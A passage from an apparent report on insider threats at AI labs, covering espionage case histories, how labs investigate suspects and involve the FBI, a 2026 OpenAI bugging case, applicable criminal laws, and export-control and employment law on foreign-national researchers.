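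Her figures cover only known spies. A recruit trained by a professional service may be harder to catch than a volunteer, so the true share of recruits could be higher. Most of the cases also involved government secrets, and the study doesn't cover foreign citizens, who include many AI researchers. The study is still a better guide than anecdotes from security training, and it suggests that a lab should put at least as much effort into disgruntled or ambitious staff as into strangers who might seduce employees.

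### Why colleagues stay silent

Colleagues can notice things that logs don't record, such as a friend's sudden money troubles or an odd interest in another team's work. They can also report when an outsider approaches them. The Google engineer who told security about the woman he had met at a gym couldn't know whether she was a spy, but he didn't need to, because Google's team checked and told him what it had concluded. People are probably more likely to report again if they hear back.

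Many people don't report concerns about colleagues, even when they hold clearances and have a duty to do so. In *Improving Supervisor and Co-Worker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (2003), a study for the Defense Department, Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies found that supervisors and staff were generally willing to report behavior with an obvious link to espionage, but reluctant to report drinking, debts or other personal problems. They didn't see what these problems had to do with national security and didn't want to damage someone's career.

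Fear of what security staff would do also helped Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guard technician who posted secret documents in an online chat group. The Air Force inspector general's 2023 review found that his supervisors had caught him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022. They told him to stop, and told him again the next month after he asked detailed questions about material he didn't need. In early 2023, another member of the unit saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job.

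According to the review, three people in the unit knew about several of these incidents but held back details because they feared security officials would overreact. The inspector general thought a full report could have ended the leaks several months earlier. The documents spread from the chat group to other websites, newspapers wrote about them in April 2023, and the FBI arrested him a week later with help from the chat service's records.

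The intern who scanned Ding's badge had an even more ordinary reason to say nothing, because to her it looked like a favor to someone avoiding Google's recent and unpopular requirement that staff return to the office. She testified that she didn't know why he was in China and that it was not uncommon for employees to scan badges for each other.

A lab can explain to staff why a borrowed badge matters for security as well as attendance. It can also promise not to punish anyone who promptly reports an embarrassing contact. Otherwise, an employee who has already spent several weekends with a suspicious new partner may hide the relationship, which gives a spy something to threaten them with. Immigrants have more to lose, because if they are fired over a misunderstanding, they may also lose their visa.

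Reports also reflect the prejudices of the people who make them. If training describes spies mainly as Chinese, staff will report Chinese colleagues for phone calls and holidays that they would ignore in a Canadian. Training is more useful if it asks staff to report particular acts, such as lending a badge or requesting files without a work reason. Even then, most reports will concern innocent people, because few employees are spies. Employees will also tell a security team less if they think its main job is to catch people who talk to journalists.

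### Warnings that nobody followed up

A report helps only if someone acts on it. Aldrich Ames began selling the CIA's secrets to Moscow in 1985, which led to the execution of at least ten Soviet citizens who had been helping the United States. In 1994, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the CIA had tolerated his heavy drinking and careless handling of secrets for years. He had also stopped filing reports about his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, and the agency didn't insist on them even after the FBI asked.

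In November 1989, a colleague told the CIA's counterintelligence staff that Ames was living far beyond his salary. The one investigator who looked into it soon left for a training course and then worked on other matters. This delayed the inquiry by more than a year, while Ames continued to spy.

The CIA eventually identified him by comparing records it could have compared much earlier. In 1992, an officer on a small team investigating the agency's losses checked his bank deposits against a list of his meetings with the diplomat. Several times, he had deposited thousands of dollars within a few days of a lunch. The FBI then opened a full investigation, found a torn note about a meeting in his trash, and arrested him in February 1994.

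The CIA had known about the meetings since 1985 because it had approved them, and the bank would have given investigators the deposit records. Google likewise had Ding's badge scans and network addresses in a single database. Putting records in one place achieves little unless someone is assigned to compare them and has enough time to do it.

### People whom the checks did not reach

Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2003 that he had escaped detection because of serious weaknesses in the FBI's internal security, not because he was unusually clever. The FBI never gave him a polygraph test in his 25 years there and had no effective way to check its agents' finances.

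The FBI also missed several chances to catch Hanssen. In 1990, his brother-in-law, another FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen seemed to have too much cash, but nobody investigated. A few years later, Hanssen got into a superior's computer without permission. He said he had wanted to show that the system was insecure, and his superiors believed him. He repeatedly searched the FBI's case files for his own name and address to find out whether he was under suspicion. The system recorded those searches, but nobody reviewed the logs.

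The FBI assumed that the spy worked at the CIA and spent years investigating Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer. It identified Hanssen only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for Moscow's file on the spy. The file included a recording of Hanssen's voice, which FBI staff recognized, and a plastic bag with his fingerprints.

A lab could make the same mistake by exempting its own investigators from monitoring, or by monitoring junior engineers more closely than executives. Investigators and executives can both reach a great deal of sensitive information. Few employees would feel comfortable questioning the head of security about a suspicious search, such as one for his own name.

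Edward Snowden had a different kind of exemption, because he was a contractor who helped run the NSA's computers in Hawaii and moving large amounts of data looked like part of his job. A House Intelligence Committee report in 2016 said he began copying files in bulk in the summer of 2012, soon after a quarrel with managers. Snowden's supporters and some journalists disputed much of that report. The NSA separately told Congress that a colleague had typed a password into Snowden's computer at his request and that Snowden had captured it. Snowden denies stealing passwords.

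President Obama's order on insider threats was less than a year old when Edward Snowden began copying NSA documents. Officials later told Reuters that the Hawaii site where he worked had not yet installed the agency's newest monitoring software because the site's network connection was too slow. The NSA learned what Snowden had done when he failed to return from leave and newspapers began to publish the documents in June 2013. He then identified himself as the source.

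AI labs employ many people in Snowden's position, because someone has to maintain the computers that store the weights. People in these jobs normally make large copies, so a lab would do better to compare each copy with an approved task and ask about any that don't match.

In the cases of Hanssen, Snowden, Teixeira and Ding, the decisive information came from outside the organization's monitoring. Ames is the exception, but the CIA took about seven years to compare his records. These famous failures probably make insider-risk programs look worse than they are, because when an agency quietly moves a troubled employee away from secrets, no trial or official review follows. Agencies and labs publish too little for outsiders to judge how often this happens.

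A lab can look for the same faults before a thief finds them. It can have one tester carry a colleague's badge into the office while the colleague logs in from another country, and see whether anyone calls. It can also review a sample of closed cases to see whether investigators searched the person's earlier activity or just accepted the explanation. Some of the tests should use an executive's account, since an analyst may be reluctant to ask an executive about strange activity even after noticing it.

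## Investigating a suspect and calling in the FBI

When an alarm or a colleague's report points to an employee, a lab has to act before it knows whether that person has done anything wrong. It can monitor them quietly, cut off their access, confront them, dismiss them or call the FBI. The order matters because most of these steps alert the suspect, which the lab can't undo.

### Five responses and their risks

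Watching quietly gives a lab the best chance of learning what a thief has taken and who is supposed to receive it. It is also the kindest choice if the employee is innocent, since they may never learn that anyone suspected them. But a guilty employee may keep stealing while the lab watches. The lab can limit the damage by moving its most valuable files out of reach under a routine pretext, such as server maintenance, and leaving the employee's other access unchanged.

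The law limits how a lab can monitor its staff. An employer may generally read messages on its own systems if it has told staff it does so, and it may put a camera that doesn't record sound in a meeting room. But an employer that secretly records its employees' private conversations with a hidden microphone can commit the same federal crime as a spy who bugs the room.

Revoking an employee's access stops further copying but doesn't recover what was already taken. Google's monitoring detected suspicious activity by Samaneh Ghandali, an engineer, and Google revoked her access in August 2023, according to L'Orient Today's *US charges engineers with sending Google trade secrets to Iran*. Prosecutors say she traveled to Iran that December, and that a personal device associated with her opened the documents during the trip. They also say the suspects destroyed files and other records. The Justice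 Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* lists charges of obstruction of justice as well as theft. Employees who suddenly lose access can guess why, and they still have their own phones and laptops.

Confronting a suspect can quickly clear up an innocent mistake, but it can also prompt a guilty person to flee. In December 2015, Twitter questioned Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer, about his searches of users' data, took his work laptop and escorted him from the building. According to the FBI's complaint, he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. Courthouse News' *Ex-Twitter Worker in Saudi Spying Case Released on Bond* reports that prosecutors later accused him of looking up private information on more than 6,000 users.

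A company's interviewer also has to be careful about offering a suspect a deal, because threatening to report someone to the police unless they pay can be extortion under California law.

Dismissing a suspect protects the lab's systems about as well as cutting their access does, but former employees have little reason to answer questions because the lab has lost its main leverage, the threat of firing them. A quiet dismissal may also let a thief get a job at another lab, since many companies will confirm only a former employee's job title and dates of employment.

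The FBI has powers that the lab lacks. Its agents can get warrants to search a home or a phone, and they can arrest someone who is about to leave the country. But once the lab calls in the FBI, it loses control of the case. The FBI may ask it to keep the suspect at work for months, or may decide not to investigate. Prosecutors decide when the public finds out. A judge can keep the trade secrets out of the public record, but can't hide the fact that the company lost them.

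A mistaken referral can ruin an innocent person's career even if no trial follows, as happened to several Chinese-born scientists whose charges prosecutors later dropped. California law protects an employer that reports a suspicion to the police from a defamation suit, unless the employer knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored signs that it was.

A lab that mainly wants its files back can also sue. A 2016 federal law lets a judge, in extreme cases, order officers to seize stolen material before the suspect hears about the lawsuit.

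A former FBI agent helps most by knowing what evidence will hold up in court. An IT worker who switches on a suspect's laptop to look through it may change the dates on its files, which a defense lawyer can use to challenge the evidence. A trained investigator makes an exact copy first and records everyone who handles the original.

Former agents should also know when a company has to stop searching. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not by private companies. But if a company searches a desk because the FBI asked it to, a court may treat the company's staff as government agents and exclude what they found.

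The same background can mislead an investigator, because agents are used to building cases for prosecutors, while a lab often just needs to find out whether a researcher copied a folder by mistake.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, staff often used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and business deals.

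OpenAI says it used its own AI models to work out where the device had come from, and that this led it to an employee, Abdulrahman Alfozan. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes the company's statement, which doesn't explain how the models did it. OpenAI sells these models, so it has an interest in crediting them, but the claim is plausible. Screening thousands of employees for an unknown spy produces mostly false alarms, but here investigators already had a place and a two-day period, and a model could help them search logs for people connected with both.

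The criminal complaint relies on evidence other than a model's answer, which isn't proof. It says security cameras recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although only executives and their assistants could book it. It also says he asked an internal tool where the company's leaders met and where they met outside partners. Between September 24 and 30, someone using a chatbot account associated with his wife asked how to build and hide a recorder.

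The room had no camera when the device was planted. One was in place by early October, according to the L.A. Times' *Here's what we know about the man*. On October 5 it recorded Alfozan entering the room and, prosecutors say, looking behind the television. The same day, he left a bag unattended elsewhere in the office. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security staff opened the bag and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder.

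According to a photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, the October 5 footage shows the suspect planting the device. It can't be the device in the complaint, because OpenAI had found that one five days earlier. The footage is still damaging if, as prosecutors say, he had no right to be in the room.

Who decided to open the bag could matter at trial. The Fourth Amendment doesn't apply if OpenAI's staff opened it on their own initiative, but if the FBI asked them to, the defense could try to exclude the second recorder from evidence. OpenAI said in its statement that it referred the matter to the FBI, but didn't say when.

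The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9, and OpenAI almost certainly fired him the same day. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reports that, according to the company, it fired him on the day of his arrest. The National dates the arrest to October 8, but prosecutors and most other outlets give October 9. The Standard's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* puts both events on October 9. Accounts of his dismissal differ, partly because some list it before the referral to the FBI, as if OpenAI had fired him first.

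OpenAI therefore kept him on staff for nine days after it found the recorder. If it had dismissed him when it first suspected him, it would have had neither the October 5 footage nor the second recorder. The risk was that he could go on listening to colleagues or leave, and he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12.

The court unsealed the complaint on October 13. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the only charge as using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state, but Attorney General Todd Blanche linked the case to the theft of intellectual property, which he called a serious threat to national security. OpenAI said it had no indication "at this time" that Alfozan had improperly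 accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

OpenAI found the device's contents encrypted and recovered no files from the memory card. The audio that prosecutors describe comes from Alfozan's own computer, where they say they found hundreds of files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) reports the prosecutors' claim that dozens of these were conversations recorded at OpenAI throughout September. If that is right, and the recorder behind the television had been there for only two days, as OpenAI thinks, it can't have made most of those recordings. Another hidden recorder could have made them, or Alfozan could have recorded meetings he attended.

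### Saudi contacts and the defense

Prosecutors described Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia mainly to argue that he would flee if a judge released him. They say he often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI project there. When this person wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, Alfozan replied "100", a common way of agreeing.

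They also say that he opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and searched an internal tool for meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays Fortune's reporting, adds that his phone held photographs of another recorder and of television panels in other OpenAI rooms. Prosecutors think he may have been preparing to plant more devices. His wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest, and prosecutors say a member of the Saudi military paid for their tickets.

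If these claims are true, Alfozan had powerful contacts and an unusual interest in OpenAI's dealings with Saudi Arabia, but the claims don't show that anyone in the Saudi government asked him to record a meeting. He was a partner at an investment firm in Riyadh and had said on a podcast that he hoped to return home to work eventually. He could have wanted the information for a future job or an investment. Prosecutors wrote that he might have acted to enrich himself, to help a foreign government, or both.

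His first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and asked people not to draw conclusions from his client's nationality. He pointed out that prosecutors had charged Alfozan under a recording law, not as a foreign agent. Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years and had been a permanent resident since 2020. Pernik said the flight had been booked in advance, and that Alfozan had an interview for US citizenship on November 6. The interview is some evidence that he meant to come back.

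Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail on October 19. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his bail and promised not to issue him travel documents. The offer may have hurt his case, because he would lose no money by fleeing if a government had paid his bail. The United States also has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) quotes Tse as saying that once Alfozan leaves, "there's no getting him back".

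By late November, Alfozan had pleaded not guilty and hired another lawyer, David Rizk. Rizk argued in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that his client was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished. On November 24, Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. This time Alfozan himself had to put up $500,000, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

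The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that Tse cited a lack of evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government. A bail hearing considers whether a defendant will return to court and whether he endangers anyone, so Tse's decision doesn't settle whether Alfozan is guilty. Four judges approved the release of Ahmad Abouammo, the other former Twitter employee in the Saudi case, and a jury later convicted him.

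Prosecutors asked the court on November 25 to send Alfozan back to jail. KQED reported that a judge would hear the request on December 3, but coverage up to that day does not include the outcome. Jury selection is due to begin on January 20, 2027.

### What prosecutors have to prove

Four federal crimes could apply when an insider steals secrets from an AI lab. They differ mainly in what prosecutors must prove about the insider's intentions and any link to a foreign government.

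| Crime | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting oral communications | The defendant intentionally used, or tried to use, a device to capture a conversation that the speakers reasonably expected to be private; there is a link to interstate commerce, such as the premises of a national business | 5 years |
| Theft of trade secrets | The information was valuable because it was secret, and its owner took reasonable steps to protect it; the defendant knowingly took it without permission, to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner | 10 years |
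| Economic espionage | The defendant knowingly took a trade secret, intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years |
| Acting as an agent of a foreign government | The defendant acted in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the Attorney General | 10 years |

The recording charge is the simplest to prove against Alfozan. Trying to record is enough, so prosecutors don't need to recover audio from the device or show that he understood what he heard or gave it to anyone. They do have to convince a jury that he planted the device.

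The audio on his computer may not support the federal charge for any meetings he sat in. Federal law usually lets people record a conversation they are part of, unless they do it to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Making the recordings might still have broken California law, which requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to being recorded.

Prosecutors would have to identify particular secrets in the audio to add a charge of trade-secret theft. A detailed account of an unreleased training method could qualify, but office gossip would not. Their phrase "what may be trade secrets" suggests they hadn't settled this by November. A trial would also examine how well OpenAI protected the information, including how someone without permission got into the room.

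Economic espionage is even harder to prove, because the link to a foreign government has to exist at the time of the theft. The case against Linwei Ding failed on this point. In Alfozan's case, prosecutors would have to connect the recordings themselves to the Saudi state, and a job offer from a member of the royal family wouldn't be enough.

Prosecutors can use the foreign-agent law without proving a theft. The Justice Department used it against Yuance Chen and Liren Lai, two Chinese citizens whom it accused of working in the United States for China's main spy agency. The difficult part is proving that a foreign government directed or controlled the suspect, because an insider may want to please a government without taking orders from it.

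Prosecutors can also charge people who mislead investigators. They accused Abouammo of obstructing the FBI as well as acting for Saudi Arabia. The Supreme Court agreed in December 2025 to hear his argument that they brought the obstruction charge in the wrong place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee's Saudi Spying Case* (2025).

Prosecutors can add charges after an arrest. Ding first faced four counts of trade-secret theft, and the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan* lists fourteen counts, half of them for economic espionage. Prosecutors said in October that Alfozan might face further serious charges. Until they bring any, it would be a mistake for a lab to describe him as a proven spy, and a good investigator should prevent it.

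### What the government can offer

The FBI and local federal prosecutors can handle a case like Alfozan's without a special unit. Specialists help more when a theft is hard to recognize. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which began work in 2023, paired prosecutors with Commerce Department staff who knew which technology foreign buyers wanted and how they evaded export rules. Its 25 cases included the first charges against Ding, but many of the others were about smuggled goods. The Trump administration has reportedly disbanded the strike force.

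The White House answers its critics by citing the rise in counterintelligence arrests in 2025, but that figure doesn't measure convictions. Alfozan's arrest, which came nine days after OpenAI found the recorder and involved no strike force, is better evidence for the White House's position. But an FBI agent needs no technical knowledge to see why a hidden recorder is suspicious. A lab whose only evidence is an odd pattern of downloads has to find an official who can tell whether the files matter, and has to do so quickly if the suspect has booked a flight.

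The Justice Department's new task force, formed in November 2026, may provide some of that expertise, but it is too new to judge by its cases. Labs would do well to contact it and their local FBI office before they have a suspect. They can ask which records agents would want the company to keep, and whom to call if an employee is leaving the country that night.

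## Employing foreign-national researchers

The cases of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, have contributed to a dispute over whether foreigners should work with the most advanced AI. If the labs had to exclude everyone without US citizenship, they would lose many of the researchers who build their models, and parts of such a ban would be illegal. Export law already limits what some foreign employees may see, but it covers fewer people and much less information than a ban would.

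### How much the labs depend on foreign talent

About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, according to the most widely quoted figure. It originated in *Voices of Innovation*, a July 2023 report by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. CSET listed the 100 researchers at American institutions with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 who scored highest on a measure that combines the two. The lists overlapped, leaving 217 people. China was the most common place of origin, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14.

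The 70 percent figure reflects how much American AI has depended on immigration, but it doesn't measure how many people a ban on foreign nationals would remove. CSET counted anyone born or educated abroad without knowing their citizenship, so a professor who left Shanghai in 1985 and became an American citizen ten years later would be included. About three-quarters of the 217 held university posts when they published, and most were late in their careers or retired, while the typical employee of a frontier lab is much younger.

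Sources use a second figure, 38 percent, for two different measures. Just Security gives it as the share of authors at leading AI conferences in 2024 who took their first degree in China. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025), which uses data from the research group MacroPolo, gives it as the share of top researchers working at US institutions in 2022 who came from China. Another 37 percent came from the United States. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) puts China's share of top researchers worldwide at 47 percent, up from 29 percent in 2019.

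The 2024 figures, published on a website called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, are hard to trust. They put the share of China-educated researchers who work in China at 11 percent, whereas the original project found 37 percent in 2019 and later reported that more were staying. The 2022 figures are more reliable but also limited. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a random sample of 186 papers with 867 authors and a margin of error of 7 percent, so the one-point gap between Chinese and American researchers is within the margin of error. MacroPolo also used the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for their origin.

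No lab publishes the nationalities of its researchers. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 new recruits. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a New York Times report, says that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China. Labs are also seeking more work visas. Business Today (2026) reports that certified applications under H-1B, the main visa program for skilled workers, rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI between the second quarter of fiscal 2025 and the same quarter of fiscal 2026. An application doesn't always lead to a hire.

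Most top Chinese AI researchers who work in the United States stay. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 who were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and 10 had moved to Chinese ones. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models compete with American ones. People can use these findings to argue against restrictions because so few researchers left, or for them because of what Yang built.

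### What export law restricts

The United States requires a license to export some kinds of technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use certain products. If a lab shares controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats that as an export to the person's country, called a deemed export. A lab can do this by sending an email, having a conversation or letting the person glance at a screen.

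"Foreign person" is a narrower term than "foreign national" because it excludes permanent residents and people with US asylum or refugee status. The Commerce Department, which regulates exports of most civilian technology, looks at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it treats a researcher who left China and became Canadian as Canadian. The State Department's stricter rules for weapons also count citizenships a person has given up.

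Most research at an AI lab involves no controlled technology, but a model can produce some on request. A chipmaker can lock its controlled designs in one folder and record who opens it. An AI lab cannot do the same, because the information may not exist until someone asks the model for it. In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel recommend that labs record what employees ask internal models and what the models answer.

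They also recommend a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who at a company may access controlled technology and under what conditions. Defense contractors and chipmakers have used these plans for decades. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and company checks on whether the plan works.

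Suppose a lab wants to hire Dr. Liu, a Chinese citizen, to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. Before she arrives, the lab must declare on the H-1B form whether it needs an export license for the technology she will see.

The lab first checks the researcher's immigration status. She will hold a temporary visa, so she is a foreign person under the deemed-export rule. If she later becomes a permanent resident, the rule will stop applying to her, even though her nationality, relatives and loyalties will not have changed.

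Next, the lab works out what the tests could reveal, although nobody can be sure before running them. The model might refuse to answer or repeat material from a published textbook, and neither result would need a license. It might also describe an unpublished way to produce a dangerous pathogen, which could be controlled technology.

The lab then looks for a license exception. Some cover citizens of partner countries, so a German colleague may not need a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. The lab has to apply for a license for Dr. Liu alone and include her résumé, which officials use to judge whether she might pass the technology on. She must stay away from the controlled work while they decide.

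If the answers could fall under the State Department's weapons rules, applying for a license is almost pointless, because the department's policy is to refuse them for Chinese nationals. The lab would probably give the weapons tests to someone else. Dr. Liu could still use the model for other research, and could write the software that runs the tests as long as she didn't see the dangerous answers.

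Finally, the lab blocks her account from opening the test results, explains the limits to her and her manager, and reviews the records from time to time. If the model accidentally gives her a controlled answer, those records will help the lab report what happened.

None of these steps tests whether Dr. Liu is a spy. An American colleague could take over the weapons tests without anyone asking about his debts or foreign contacts, unless the lab vets him for other reasons. A technology control plan is a poor substitute for vetting, though it keeps the lab within the law and limits what a few people can see.

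### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order that went much further than Dr. Liu's case. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to get a license before allowing foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter, which applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

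Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the order to an Amazon researcher who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that attackers could use the model to find flaws in software; the order had little to do with spying by employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the letter gave no details that would allow a comparison.

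Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for all of them. It also cut off its own foreign employees. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which relays reporting by The New York Times, says the White House gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes and that managers' explanations to staff changed several times. Nearly a week later, many employees still didn't know the reason for the order.

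Anthropic described the order as covering "foreign national" employees, but the letter said "foreign person". If Lutnick meant that term as export law defines it, Anthropic employees who are permanent residents could have kept working with the models. Facing criminal penalties and a 90-minute deadline, Anthropic had good reason to choose the broader reading. But that reading can extend a rule about visa holders to people who have lived in America for decades.

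In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter didn't cover Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access. Its foreign employees had been officially barred from the company's two main models, Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for 18 days.

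The legal basis was weak in places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, explains that the Commerce Department cited its power over emerging technologies and a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated a model as controlled technology, or access to a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers doubt it has that power now.

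An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The court may not rule now that the government has backed down, because it has less reason to judge an order that no longer applies. Without a ruling, the department would remain free to issue a similar order for another model.

The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported fears among employees elsewhere of a wider crackdown on foreign AI talent. According to Just Security, officials had already floated barring foreign employees from frontier models, but dropped the idea from an executive order in early June after the industry objected. By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The June order covered both which customers could get a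 model and which employees could work on it, although these are separate decisions.

### What a lab may ask

Two federal laws limit how far a lab can restrict the employment of foreign nationals on its own. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by race, religion, sex or national origin, which includes a person's ancestry. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that the law doesn't forbid discrimination by citizenship, unless the employer uses it as a cover for discrimination by national origin.

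Title VII's national security exception lets an employer reject someone who fails to meet a security requirement that the government has imposed on the job under a statute or executive order. A lab can therefore turn down an applicant who can't get a clearance that the job legally requires. The exception doesn't cover a requirement that the lab's security team set on its own, even if a former CIA officer wrote it.

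The second law, 8 U.S.C. 1324b, dates from 1986 and does cover citizenship. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents in hiring and firing. A permanent resident who doesn't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible loses this protection. People on temporary visas aren't protected, so a lab may refuse to sponsor visas altogether. But if it sponsors Germans and refuses Chinese applicants, it risks a claim under Title VII.

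An employer may limit a job to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. The Justice Department explained in guidance published in April 2023 that export rules don't require or permit employers to reserve jobs for citizens, although companies have often assumed they must. The rules treat citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum alike.

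The same month, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a case about its export checks. It had required permanent residents, but not citizens, to show a foreign passport before starting work. In 2019, Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 over job advertisements that wrongly restricted applicants by citizenship. These are small sums for a frontier lab, which would probably care more about the publicity and losing applicants.

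Enforcement also depends on who is in office. The Biden administration sued SpaceX in 2023 for allegedly discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs, and the Trump administration dropped the case in February 2025. The law protects Americans too. In 2021, Facebook agreed to pay up to $14.25 million after the Justice Department accused it of reserving jobs for visa holders.

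| Question or rule | Can a lab use it? |
|---|---|
| "May you legally work in the United States, and will you need a visa?" | Yes, if it asks everyone |
| "Are you a citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee or a person with asylum?" | Yes, to comply with export law, but separately from the check of work documents |
| "Which countries are you a citizen of?" | Yes, if export law applies and the person has none of those four statuses |
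| "Has a foreign government paid you, or asked you for information?" | Generally yes, if everyone in the same job gets the question |
| "Where were your parents born?" | Very risky, because the answer reveals national origin and little else |
| "US citizens only" | Only if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it |
| "No applicants from China" | Almost certainly not, even if they all need visas |

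Questions about relatives abroad are harder to judge. Officials ask them in clearance cases, and a lab can ask them of everyone in a sensitive job. But if the lab rejected anyone with parents in China, it would exclude far more people of Chinese origin than others, and a court could require it to show that the job makes such a rule necessary. The lab could defend its decisions more easily if it considered each person's circumstances and recorded why they mattered.

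### Nationality as a filter

Alfozan's case shows how badly the legal categories fit the problem. As a permanent resident, he was not a foreign person under export law. OpenAI could have followed every deemed-export rule and still given him the same access as an American. Rejecting him because he wasn't a citizen could have been illegal, depending on when he became eligible for citizenship and when he applied for it.

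Ding's immigration status is less clear. The Justice Department called him a Chinese national, a term that covers both visa holders and permanent residents. A ban on Chinese citizens would have kept him out of Google either way. A license rule would have applied only if he was on a visa, and only to controlled technology. A jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets, which are a separate category from controlled technology.

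Other insiders would have passed even a strict citizenship test. Ahmad Abouammo, whom a jury convicted of spying on Twitter users for Saudi Arabia, is an American citizen. Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer who grew up in China and worked for General Electric in New York, is also a citizen. A jury convicted him in 2022 of conspiring to steal turbine technology to benefit China. To exclude him, the company would have had to reject Americans born in China, which Title VII forbids.

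The earlier vetting example described a lab of 5,000 people with five spies. If 1,500 of the staff were foreign nationals and four of the spies were among them, which is a generous assumption for supporters of a ban, dismissing all 1,500 would remove four spies and 1,496 innocent people. The vetting check also caught four spies, but it wrongly flagged only about 250 people, and investigators could still clear them.

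The ban would also become less effective once foreign intelligence services adapted to it. They could concentrate on citizens, including volunteers such as Ames and Hanssen.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department has already tried a program focused on one country. It launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft, and ended it in February 2022. The department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so outside counts of the cases differ.

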